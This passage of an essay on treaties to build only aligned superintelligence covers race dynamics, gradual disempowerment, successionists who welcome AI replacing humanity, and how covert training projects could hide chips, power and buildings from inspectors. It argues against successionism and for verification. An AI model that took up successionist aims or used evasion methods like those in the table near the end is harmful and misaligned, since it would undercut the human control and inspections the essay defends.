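The first is war. A rival that expected to lose might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Rivals in a race would already understand what superintelligence would do, and the leader would find it very hard to keep such a large project secret from them. They might hold back if they thought they could win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Better security would not solve the problem either, because rivals who could no longer keep up by spying would have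 more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would next have to keep control of its superintelligence. Even if it succeeded, the few people who controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to protect its democracy might lose it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

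Perfect alignment would remove the danger of losing control, so the lone racer's expected payoff could rise above 2. If it rose above 10, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would no longer be enough. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. If alignment reduced the risk of losing control to zero, the United States would have an even stronger reason to go ahead.

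The main objection to the Manhattan Trap is that states may not behave as it assumes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless, especially while politicians dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. Roussel and colleagues find that a stag hunt is only one of four possible situations. In another, most likely when the states are almost level, each races because it fears the other's lead more than catastrophe.

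Katzke and Futerman could reply that a government that considered superintelligence science fiction would have no reason to race for it. But such a government could still race for profit, prestige or an ordinary military advantage, and "The Manhattan Trap" gives it much less reason to stop than it gives a government that takes superintelligence seriously.

Their solution also differs from an aligned-only agreement in that states would agree not to build superintelligence at all. They think inspectors could enforce this because a forbidden project would look different from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on superintelligence. Under an aligned-only agreement, approved superintelligences might run power grids, hospitals and armies. Inspecting these systems would expose many more of a country's secrets, so governments would be less willing to allow it.

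### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI. A state might begin by spying, then use cyberattacks to ruin a training run, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every government expected this response, none would make such a bid. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

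This kind of deterrence would apply to aligned systems too, because a rival would fear domination by a working system as well as disaster from a faulty one. It therefore conflicts with an aligned-only agreement. Suppose inspectors approved a Chinese superintelligence, but the United States still believed it would give China a decisive lead. If the United States sabotaged the project, China would have gained nothing by following the rules. If the agreement prohibited sabotage, the United States would have to give up its last means of stopping a system it feared.

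The main objection is that the threat might not deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues note that governments cannot easily count or measure AI as they can planes and missiles, so two rivals may disagree about which is ahead. It would also be hard to agree in advance on how much progress justified an attack. Hackers might delay a project by only a few weeks if its engineers had kept copies elsewhere, while bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would risk a nuclear war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt the proposal.

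The possibility of an attack still matters. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. States could therefore doubt the threat of attack enough to race anyway, and a war could still start during the race.

### How sharing changes the incentives

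A simple game shows why states might race even if they did not fear accidents or unaligned machines. Two states can develop superintelligence together at an agreed pace, or either can race ahead. The second column shows what each gets if the winner keeps its gains. The third shows what each gets if they must share the gains equally whoever wins, and the transfer wastes 5 units.

| What the two states do | Winner keeps the gains | Equal sharing |
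|---|---|---|
| Both hold back and develop together | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races | 95 for the racer, 20 for the other | 55 each |
| Both race | 55 each, on average | 52.5 each |

When the winner keeps its gains, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets a state 95 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 55 instead of 20 if its rival races. So both race and get 55, although both could have had 60 by holding back. Alignment does not help, because every machine in this game already does exactly what its owner wants.

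Equal sharing reverses this. If the other state holds back, a state gets 60 by also holding back and only 55 by racing. If the other state races, holding back is still slightly better, bringing 55 instead of 52.5. The terms of sharing can therefore determine whether states race, even when alignment is perfect.

A small amount of sharing would not be enough. If a lone racer had to give away 20 of its 95, it would keep 75 and still have a reason to race, so the rule would have to take at least 35. The other states must also be able to collect. If there is a chance p that they can make the winner pay its full share, a lone racer expects 55p + 95(1 − p), which is no more than 60 only if p is at least 87.5%. Collection would be hardest when it matters most, because a state with a decisive lead could ignore demands to pay.

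The model of Roussel and colleagues also suggests that the terms of sharing matter. Their formulas imply that mutual restraint between equal states would be stable, even if catastrophe were no worse than losing everything, if the loser of a race got about 61% of what the winner gained. A government that valued being ahead for its own sake would need a stronger inducement, since an equal share would not put it ahead.

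### Systems aligned with everyone

If every superintelligence were aligned with all of humanity, there would be little to fight over. Yudkowsky proposed such a design in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), partly to avoid giving people a reason to fight over what went into the machine. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. An American team and a Chinese team that both built it correctly should get much the same result, so neither would need to finish first.

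*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends including the wishes of all living humans. They see this as the obvious choice for people who disagree about everything else, though they are not certain it is ideal. Where people's wishes conflict at the deepest level, the AI would look for shared principles.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless consider the question a distraction for now. They write that nobody can yet give an AI particular goals, and that debating what superintelligence should do makes it look like a prize. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". A government that believed this would have nothing to race for. But if researchers learned to align a superintelligence, it would become more like the genie, so the discovery that made an aligned-only agreement workable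 would also weaken this reason not to race.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested a more general promise, the "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also suggested that a company could promise to share with everyone any profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. Researchers later developed this idea as the "windfall clause".

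Signing a windfall clause costs a company little because it will probably never earn enough to have to pay. For the same reason, its signature is little evidence of whether it would pay if it did earn that much. The clause also covers only money, so a company could give away its whole windfall and still decide by itself what its superintelligence did. A rival state would probably worry more about that power than about the profits.

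OpenAI's history shows why people might doubt such promises and what can help enforce them. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman saying in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. The letter called for the nonprofit to keep control because that would best protect this purpose. After hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI later said the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI still promises to distribute the benefits of AI as widely as possible and says it does not want power concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. Altman repeated his worry about concentrated power in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

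These statements may be sincere, but outsiders could press OpenAI to keep its promise only because it was subject to American law. Nobody would have similar authority over a state with a decisive lead, so sharing would have to begin before anyone won. States could own the machines jointly and require several governments to approve each major use, or they could build only systems whose own values would make them share. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. To rely on one, each country would have to trust the AI that enforced it, and inspectors would have to check whose wishes that AI served.

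### Beyond control, even if aligned

Altman and Brockman warn in *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, which is an objection to any rule that allows only aligned AI. They believe AI should give people more power over their own lives, and see this as a reason both to keep building it and to limit how much smarter than people it becomes.

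In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes how an AI could be aligned and still leave people with little control. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. In one version, the humans build bridges and kill anteaters, as the ants want, but never study disease and can only watch as an epidemic destroys the colonies. In another, they study medicine but may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its nest but cannot use an antifungal drug. In a third, they do whatever the ants would want if the ants understood what humans understand. A council of humans debates what that might be and eventually decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

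The ants in the first two versions keep some control but lose most of the help that humans could give. In the third they get more help, but they cannot understand the council's decisions, let alone correct them. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same difficulty, because it may be impossible to say what people would want from possibilities they cannot imagine. Conitzer admits that the analogy is imperfect, and suggests that many people who work on alignment are thinking of AI that is less far above us than we are above ants. If he is right, alignment might be meaningful only if that gap is limited.

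The rising limit that Altman and Brockman propose would restrict that gap. They want every leading developer to accept the same limit and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time it rises. They write that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

Like Pachocki's proposal, the essay sets no first limit and names no inspector. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it also does not specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent body decides when a limit may rise, but fair if each company decides for itself. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. A fixed annual limit would still require measuring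 capability, but not judging whether safeguards were sufficient.

Altman has also rejected the idea that people should gradually hand control to AI. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said he did not want to be a Labrador, and that companies had to guard against accidental and intentional transfers of control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how an accidental transfer might happen. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, they will have less reason to listen to people. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore its voters, and those companies can use their wealth to influence its laws. AI may also come to shape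 what people believe by producing most of their news and entertainment. People could lose their influence over society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

Rivalry between states would make this worse. If one country kept people in charge of important decisions and its rival let much faster machines make them, the first might fall behind. Both could comply with an agreement to build only aligned AI and still pressure each other to hand over more control to machines.

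### What a defender of aligned-only rules can reply

A defender of aligned-only rules could answer that properly aligned machines would help people keep their influence. The machines could warn us about decisions that would reduce it, explain the alternatives and refuse to take on responsibilities that we would later regret giving up. This is plausible if the machines are aligned with everyone. But a machine that serves only its owner may help the owner replace workers and weaken voters, because that is what the owner wants.

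The agreement could instead treat control over our own future as one of the human interests that a system must respect. A machine that steadily took decisions away from people would then fail the test, even if it was polite and useful and obeyed every order. This answers much of OpenAI's objection, but it makes inspection harder, because inspectors would have to judge the combined effect of millions of machines on a whole society, and each machine might look harmless by itself.

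A defender can also point out that a capability limit would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only AI that can replace people at most kinds of work, which is well short of superintelligence, so a limit set slightly above human ability would allow such AI. Either kind of agreement would need laws on who owns AI, who benefits from it and which decisions must remain with people. A capability limit might also delay medical advances that an aligned superintelligence could make, which is part of Amodei's case against a full stop.

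These replies do not address the possibility of a decisive lead. If every state had to stop at the same limit until safeguards improved, those behind could catch up while the leader waited, and the gap between any two states' AIs would be limited. Under an aligned-only agreement, the leader could keep pulling ahead with an AI aligned only with the leader.

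## Who would build superhuman AI even at the cost of humanity?

The states and companies discussed so far may be reckless, but they all want people to survive. An agreement to build only aligned AI offers less to someone who cares about something else more than human survival. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) predicted that millions of people would one day care more about superintelligence.

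Hugo de Garis built artificial brains from simulated neurons. He hoped that work like his would eventually produce machines of godlike intelligence, which he called "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He used the name Cosmists for people who would build artilects even though the machines might exterminate humanity. The people he called Terrans would try to stop them, by killing them if necessary. He expected the two camps to fight a war late this century that would kill billions, a figure he reached by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon. Some people hoped to avoid the conflict by adding artificial parts to their own brains. De Garis thought this naive, because people would not all change at the same speed, and Terrans would see an upgraded human as an artilect in disguise.

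He called himself a Cosmist at heart, but wrote the book so that humanity could stop the Cosmists if it wanted to. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he continued his own work even though he wondered whether it would make him a worse monster than they were.

### The case for Cosmism

The argument that moved de Garis most was about scale. People live for about 80 years on one planet among billions of stars, while an artilect could live forever, travel through the universe and come to understand it. He asks readers to imagine an alien who visited Earth three billion years ago and altered every bacterium so that nothing larger could ever evolve. There would have been no plants, animals or Beethoven. He thinks that would have been a tragedy, even though the larger creatures that did evolve have eaten enormous numbers of bacteria, and that never building artilects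 would be a similar tragedy.

The analogy with bacteria is weaker than it looks, because bacteria still exist. It may support creating something greater than ourselves, but not letting that thing exterminate us. Unlike bacteria, we can also be asked for our opinion.

De Garis also thought Cosmism could serve as a religion for people who found the traditional ones unbelievable, since it offered gods they could help build. He added that people are naturally curious and that, in a rich, bored world, they would want a great project.

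In his last two arguments, he explains why artilects might arrive even if few people shared this faith. He expected customers to buy talking computers, household robots and teaching machines, and to replace them with cleverer ones every few years. Once millions of jobs depended on the industry, its owners would fight any limit on the machines' intelligence. He thought the military momentum would be stronger still, because neither the United States nor China could let the other build more intelligent weapons. Both governments would therefore protect their weapons laboratories from public opposition.

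An aligned-only agreement could reduce this momentum because customers and generals both want machines that obey them, but it gives no similar incentive to someone who wants to build a god.

### What de Garis thought about control and secrecy

De Garis very much doubted that anyone could keep machines friendly once they were well beyond human intelligence. He believed that engineers would have to build artificial brains by directed evolution, the brute-force method that Yudkowsky discussed. Directed evolution can produce working circuits that nobody understands, so nobody could predict how the machines would treat people. He dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for keeping robots friendly to humans as naive. Factory tests would not solve the problem either, since a machine as clever as its examiners could be dangerous during the test. If he was right, a strict aligned-only agreement would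 forbid every artilect, and a Cosmist would gain nothing by signing it.

He also expected Cosmists to evade a ban. In his scenario, a series of accidents leads the United Nations to seek a limit on machine intelligence, but a country that depends on the industry, such as Japan, may refuse to adopt it. Cosmists move to countries without a ban or with lax police, or go underground. He thought democracies would have to spy on their citizens to enforce the limit if the necessary equipment ever fitted in a basement. He said that as a Cosmist leader he would found a secret society and move a few hundred people to an asteroid, with a mining company as cover.

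The asteroid is far-fetched, but the rest is more plausible, because a ban gives determined people a reason to hide and cheaper equipment makes hiding easier. This doesn't settle how well inspectors could find them.

### The audience votes

In a later conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis reports that he usually asked audiences after his talks whether they personally felt that humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe out humanity. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the audiences divided roughly evenly, with results such as 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60.

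At first he suspected that people were voting almost at random because the ideas were so new to them. He changed his talks to describe the possible deaths more vividly, but the results stayed near the middle. He concluded that most people were divided within themselves, as he was.

The votes are still poor evidence that half of humanity is Cosmist. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical, and this audience had just listened to a Cosmist. As de Garis reports the question, it had no "not sure" option, so a room full of undecided people would also have split about evenly. It also gave no size for the risk, so one person could have voted yes with a one-in-a-million danger in mind and another with a one-in-two danger. De Garis gives only rough percentages and does not say how many people voted. He himself guessed that most people would side with the Terrans when the choice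 became real.

### People who welcome a successor

Successionists think it could be good for AI to replace humanity, though they disagree about how and when.

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these children every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. He imagined a peaceful transition in which taxes on companies run by robots would support people in a comfortable retirement, and the robots would have to obey human laws, at least for a time.

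Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is probably the most eminent successionist working in AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons: humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that we can choose to regard our successors as our offspring and be proud of them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he warned against keeping AI systems in an inferior position.

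An agreement to build only aligned AI would undermine the first of those steps if every government and developer kept it. Sutton's conclusion depends on nobody being able to decide for humanity as a whole, and the agreement would be such a decision. He could reply that the agreement would not last.

Daniel Faggella is more selective about what should replace us. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* and other episodes of his podcast, he asks researchers how people should define and create a "worthy successor", by which he means an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life. Most possible AIs would fail that test, and he told WIRED in 2025 that his group wanted, if anything, to slow AI down so that it went in the right direction.

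Effective accelerationism is a looser movement that began online in 2022. The physicist Guillaume Verdon and a co-author, both using pseudonyms, wrote its founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The *Notes* say that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. They also say that the laws of thermodynamics favour civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. But a physical tendency is not a reason to want its result, just as the body's tendency to decay is not a reason for doctors to speed it up. Many people who use the movement's label simply want fast progress and little regulation, and expect humans to benefit.

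Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is often listed as a successionist, but the evidence is hearsay. Elon Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, gives a milder account. He recalls Page saying that digital life was the natural next step in evolution and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people left digital minds free. Musk later became a competitor of Google's, and Page does not seem to have published any statement of the view.

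### Who could accept an aligned-only agreement?

Sutton would probably refuse such an agreement. He objects to inferior status for AI and, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, compares regulating AI to "centralized control" of people. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Faggella might accept a treaty that stopped a careless race, but he would want inspectors to ask whether a machine was worthy to succeed us. A machine could pass that test without serving human interests at all.

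A successionist who does not want anybody killed might still sign the agreement, because it might only delay the transition to AI successors. If the parties built an AI based on Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, it might conclude that people would want successors if they were better informed. Someone who thinks successors are better regardless of what people want would see no reason to wait for that conclusion.

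Other people do not want humanity to end but would accept some risk of it in return for a large benefit. An agreement is meant to reduce that risk, but it would also delay the benefit, and whether they would be better off may depend on their age. Suppose that superintelligence would cure ageing, that building it now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting 15 years for an aligned design reduces the risk to 2%. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year has a 46% chance of living that long, so their chance of benefiting is 80% if the world builds now and 45% if it waits. For someone whose annual chance of dying is 0.2%, waiting raises the chance of benefiting from 80% to 95%. With these invented figures, the older person would build now and the younger one would wait, if each cared only about their own life. Most people also care about their children, which favours waiting.

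People who fear a rival more than they fear AI are easier to satisfy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders who want governments and other outsiders to restrain everyone at once. They would not object in principle to an agreement that their rivals kept and that addressed their fear of being dominated by a rival's aligned AI.

The last and smallest group wants destruction for its own sake. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, recruited scientists, raised a lot of money and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. No agreement could satisfy such a group. If "aligned" meant only obedient to its owner, an AI that carried out the group's wishes would count as aligned, so the agreement would have to rule out that definition.

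### Can a better successor justify replacing people?

The most careful successionists start from the claim, accepted by many philosophers, that a mind's value does not depend on what it is made of. If an AI could feel more joy, understand more and live longer than any human, its life might be worth more than a human life. A universe full of such minds might then be better than one with only humans.

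Even on its own terms, the successionist argument depends on the machines being conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that. Machines that felt nothing would have no joy, however much they understood. Replacing people with them would destroy everything the successionist values, and the mistake would be irreversible.

De Garis's version also justifies too much. He says that to a Cosmist, one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings. If so, a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating one would be worth a trillion human lives, more than 100 times the number of people alive. Any scheme with even that small a chance of success would justify killing everyone. An argument that can excuse anything in this way gives us good reason to doubt the number it starts from.

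A third difficulty is that a better outcome does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Successionists compare AI to children, but children normally take over after their parents have lived out their own lives. A child who killed his parents to inherit early would not be justified by making better use of the inheritance.

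Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, calls these views "pro-extinctionist". Torres distinguishes our species disappearing from our species disappearing without a successor. Writers who count future digital beings as part of "humanity" can say they oppose human extinction while welcoming a future with no human beings. Torres extends this criticism to many people who want AI to be aligned, because they too hope for a world run by posthumans. Torres also objects that a small, wealthy group is making the choice for everybody else.

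This matters for the wording of an agreement, because if the parties defined "human interests" loosely, a system that phased out ordinary people in favour of something grander might qualify as aligned. They could prevent this by protecting people who want to remain as they are. But Torres treats a person who chooses to replace parts of her own brain too much like a developer who decides for everyone else by letting AI replace them.

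Successionists have several replies to the objection that humanity hasn't consented to being replaced. Nobody agreed to be born, and no earlier generation voted for the world that replaced its own. The minds that AI might bring into existence can't vote either, although they could one day far outnumber humans. And if humans may veto a successor merely because they hold power now, that looks like "might makes right", which would equally entitle a stronger AI to push them aside.

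The first reply shows that some changes are acceptable without everyone's consent, but losing your life, or all say over it, is very different from growing up in a changed world. Philosophers disagree about whether we can wrong minds that do not yet exist by not creating them, but even if we can, it would not follow that we may kill people to make room for them. The last reply fails because the case for a veto depends on people having lives to lose rather than on their power, and they would still have lives to lose if AI became stronger than they are.

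The title of Faggella's episode with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, suggests another answer. People may have little control to surrender, because they have never directed history as a single group. But people can choose governments, keep property and sometimes stop a dangerous technology, and they can still lose this limited influence.

Not all successionists reject consent. Sutton told Patel that he would like change to be voluntary rather than imposed on people. If he means that people could refuse succession altogether, he is closer to the defenders of an agreement than his reputation suggests. But he also claims that succession is inevitable, which makes it hard to see how people could refuse it.

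Some people at the successionists' own meetings also disagree with them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, where the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. It is uncertain whether AI could remain a tool at superhuman levels, but developers could stop at a level where it does.

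### How common are these views?

Polls of the American public don't show the even split that de Garis found. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though Republicans worried less than Democrats about speed.

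The poll had no question about replacing humanity, so we cannot use it to count successionists. The 8% who want AI to develop faster probably include many people who want better medicine or higher wages. The two in ten who rated human control as less important may have thought it was not in danger, or that protecting it was not the government's job.

Many people who worry about AI still want it developed. In a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Superintelligence in particular had less support. In a 2023 poll reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, 63% of American voters said that regulation should actively prevent it. These results suggest that far more Americans fear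 falling behind China than want AI to replace humanity. The polls did not measure opinion in China or other countries whose agreement would be needed.

Public opinion may also differ from the opinions of people who could build superintelligence. De Garis expected the Cosmists to include some of the world's richest and most brilliant people. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured how likely they think a disaster is, not whether they would find one acceptable. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer to one version of the question was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. A researcher who gives that answer and continues to advance AI accepts some risk or thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing, neither of which means wanting AI to replace humanity.

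The leaders of large AI companies publicly reject successionism. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI was "very proudly on team humanity", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* questions why anyone who expects AI to remove much of humanity's relevance would rush to build that future.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was more explicit that November. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought people would struggle to control machines a thousand times smarter than themselves. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr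 Wang* (2026) reports that he added the next day that "this path is not inevitable".

Such statements are weak evidence, because a chief executive who welcomed the end of humanity would have good reason to hide it. Wang also believes that the industry's "default path" leads to an outcome he doesn't want, and The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he does not say whether Meta is on that path. A company can reject a handover and still help cause one. But publicly rejecting replacement makes it harder for an executive to steer a company openly towards it, since employees and investors could hold his words against him.

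### How few are enough?

An agreement that almost everyone supported could still fail if one capable group refused. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general form of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can take an action alone, whether it happens depends on the member most in favour of it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one member will act.

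Suppose that 50 groups could build a dangerous superintelligence and that each has an independent 2% chance of doing so. The chance that all 50 refrain is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 64%. The table shows how this result changes with the number of groups and the chance that each builds.

| Chance that each group builds | 3 groups | 10 groups | 50 groups |
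|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99.5% |

Even if no group were Cosmist, one might still build a harmful system by mistake. Suppose that building the system would do two units of net harm, and that each group honestly estimates the effect but typically errs by one unit in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, each group has slightly more than a 2% chance of concluding that the system would do good. With 50 well-meaning groups, at least one would probably make that mistake and build it. A successionist would be more likely to build it than any one of these groups, because he would count some of the harm as a benefit.

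Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group's judgement, even when their own evidence seems to favour acting. An agreement could turn that advice into a rule. If five groups each had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a system, and at least three had to approve it before anyone built it, the chance of a mistake would be less than 1 in 10,000. If any one of the five could go ahead alone, the chance would be almost 10%. However, such a rule restrains only those who respect the others' judgement, so it would not stop a convinced Cosmist.

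The 64% also depends on the groups deciding independently. If all 50 reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, either all or none would build, and the chance would be 2%. Real groups read the same research, so the chance would probably be somewhere between 2% and 64%. But groups can change their minds. If each group had a 2% chance of deciding to build each year, five groups would reach the same 64% in ten years. A reckless group can also do harm without finishing first, because its presence may push a careful front-runner to cut precautions.

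Most people who would like to build a superintelligence cannot. They would need money, many advanced chips and people who know how to use them. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models. Most of the chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A lone philosopher has none of these resources, and even Sutton would need wealthy backers and a large team.

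These requirements reduce the danger by limiting how many groups could build superhuman AI. If each capable group has a 2% chance of building it, cutting the number of groups from 50 to ten lowers the overall chance from 64% to 18%. Each group's own chance should fall too, because a successionist leader would need help from investors, suppliers and employees to break an agreement, and most of them presumably want to live.

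That protection is weaker if the leader can hide his motives. He could tell investors that the project will make them rich and engineers that it is safe, and some would believe him, so only the leader would need to be a successionist. A head of state could supply the money and chips without persuading any investors.

De Garis wrote that as worried scientists resigned from weapons laboratories, a higher proportion of those who stayed would be Cosmists, and the laboratories might begin to select recruits for their opinions. The same thing could happen in companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had warned about the dangers of AI, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. One resignation makes little difference, but if people with doubts leave more often than others, a company slowly loses those most likely to refuse an order.

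The number of capable groups will also grow if training becomes cheaper. If a system cost $10 billion to train today and better methods halved the cost every year, a similar one would cost about $10 million in ten years, which thousands of companies and many individuals could afford. A group that stole a finished model would not have to pay for training. The parties could not rely on high costs to keep other groups out for long, and would have to tighten their control of chips and trained models as costs fell.

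## Could a forbidden system be built in secret?

Most groups cannot afford to build superhuman AI, but a government or a rich company could sign an agreement and then break it in secret. To do so, it would need thousands of specialised chips, somewhere to house them, a great deal of electricity, skilled staff and training data.

| What training needs | Traces it leaves | How a cheat might hide it |
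|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory, sales, customs and tax records | Smuggling, or buying through front companies |
| Electricity | Grid demand, power lines, waste heat | Private generators, or sharing a factory's supply |
| Buildings | Satellite images, permits, cooling equipment | Using an existing building or going underground |
| Specialists | Job changes, gaps in publication, talk among colleagues | Moving them to a secret government laboratory |
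| Data | Very few | Copying the data onto disks |

Chips are the easiest part of a secret AI project to trace because so few companies can make them. ASML builds only about 60 of its most advanced chip-printing machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. A country would struggle to equip an advanced chip factory in secret, but it could hide a building full of finished chips much more easily.

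### A covert project with 10,000 chips

AI chips are usually counted in units of Nvidia's H100. Suppose a covert project has 10,000 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 14 megawatts (MW).

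That is small by the AI industry's standards. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in five months of training. The covert project would need about four years to perform as many.

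The covert site would also use little electricity compared with ordinary industry. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 480 MW. The covert site would draw 3% as much, so in an industrial district its electricity use alone would not reveal it.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. A 14 MW site is therefore just large enough to be found, but the same capacity split across three sites of under 5 MW each might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s because they assume less power per chip.

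### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors would do better to track chips than to search for buildings. Each party would declare its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would also register each new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored site. This could begin immediately if governments allowed inspectors in.

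Chips that already exist are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but the large data centres it identified from public sources held only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Intelligence agencies could find many that Epoch AI could not, and if every new chip went to a monitored site, they would need to search only once.

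Fithian is optimistic because companies keep records of such expensive purchases. An American business that spends $10 million on computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities, since it would otherwise lose a large deduction. But this incentive does not apply to a defence ministry, which does not need a tax deduction.

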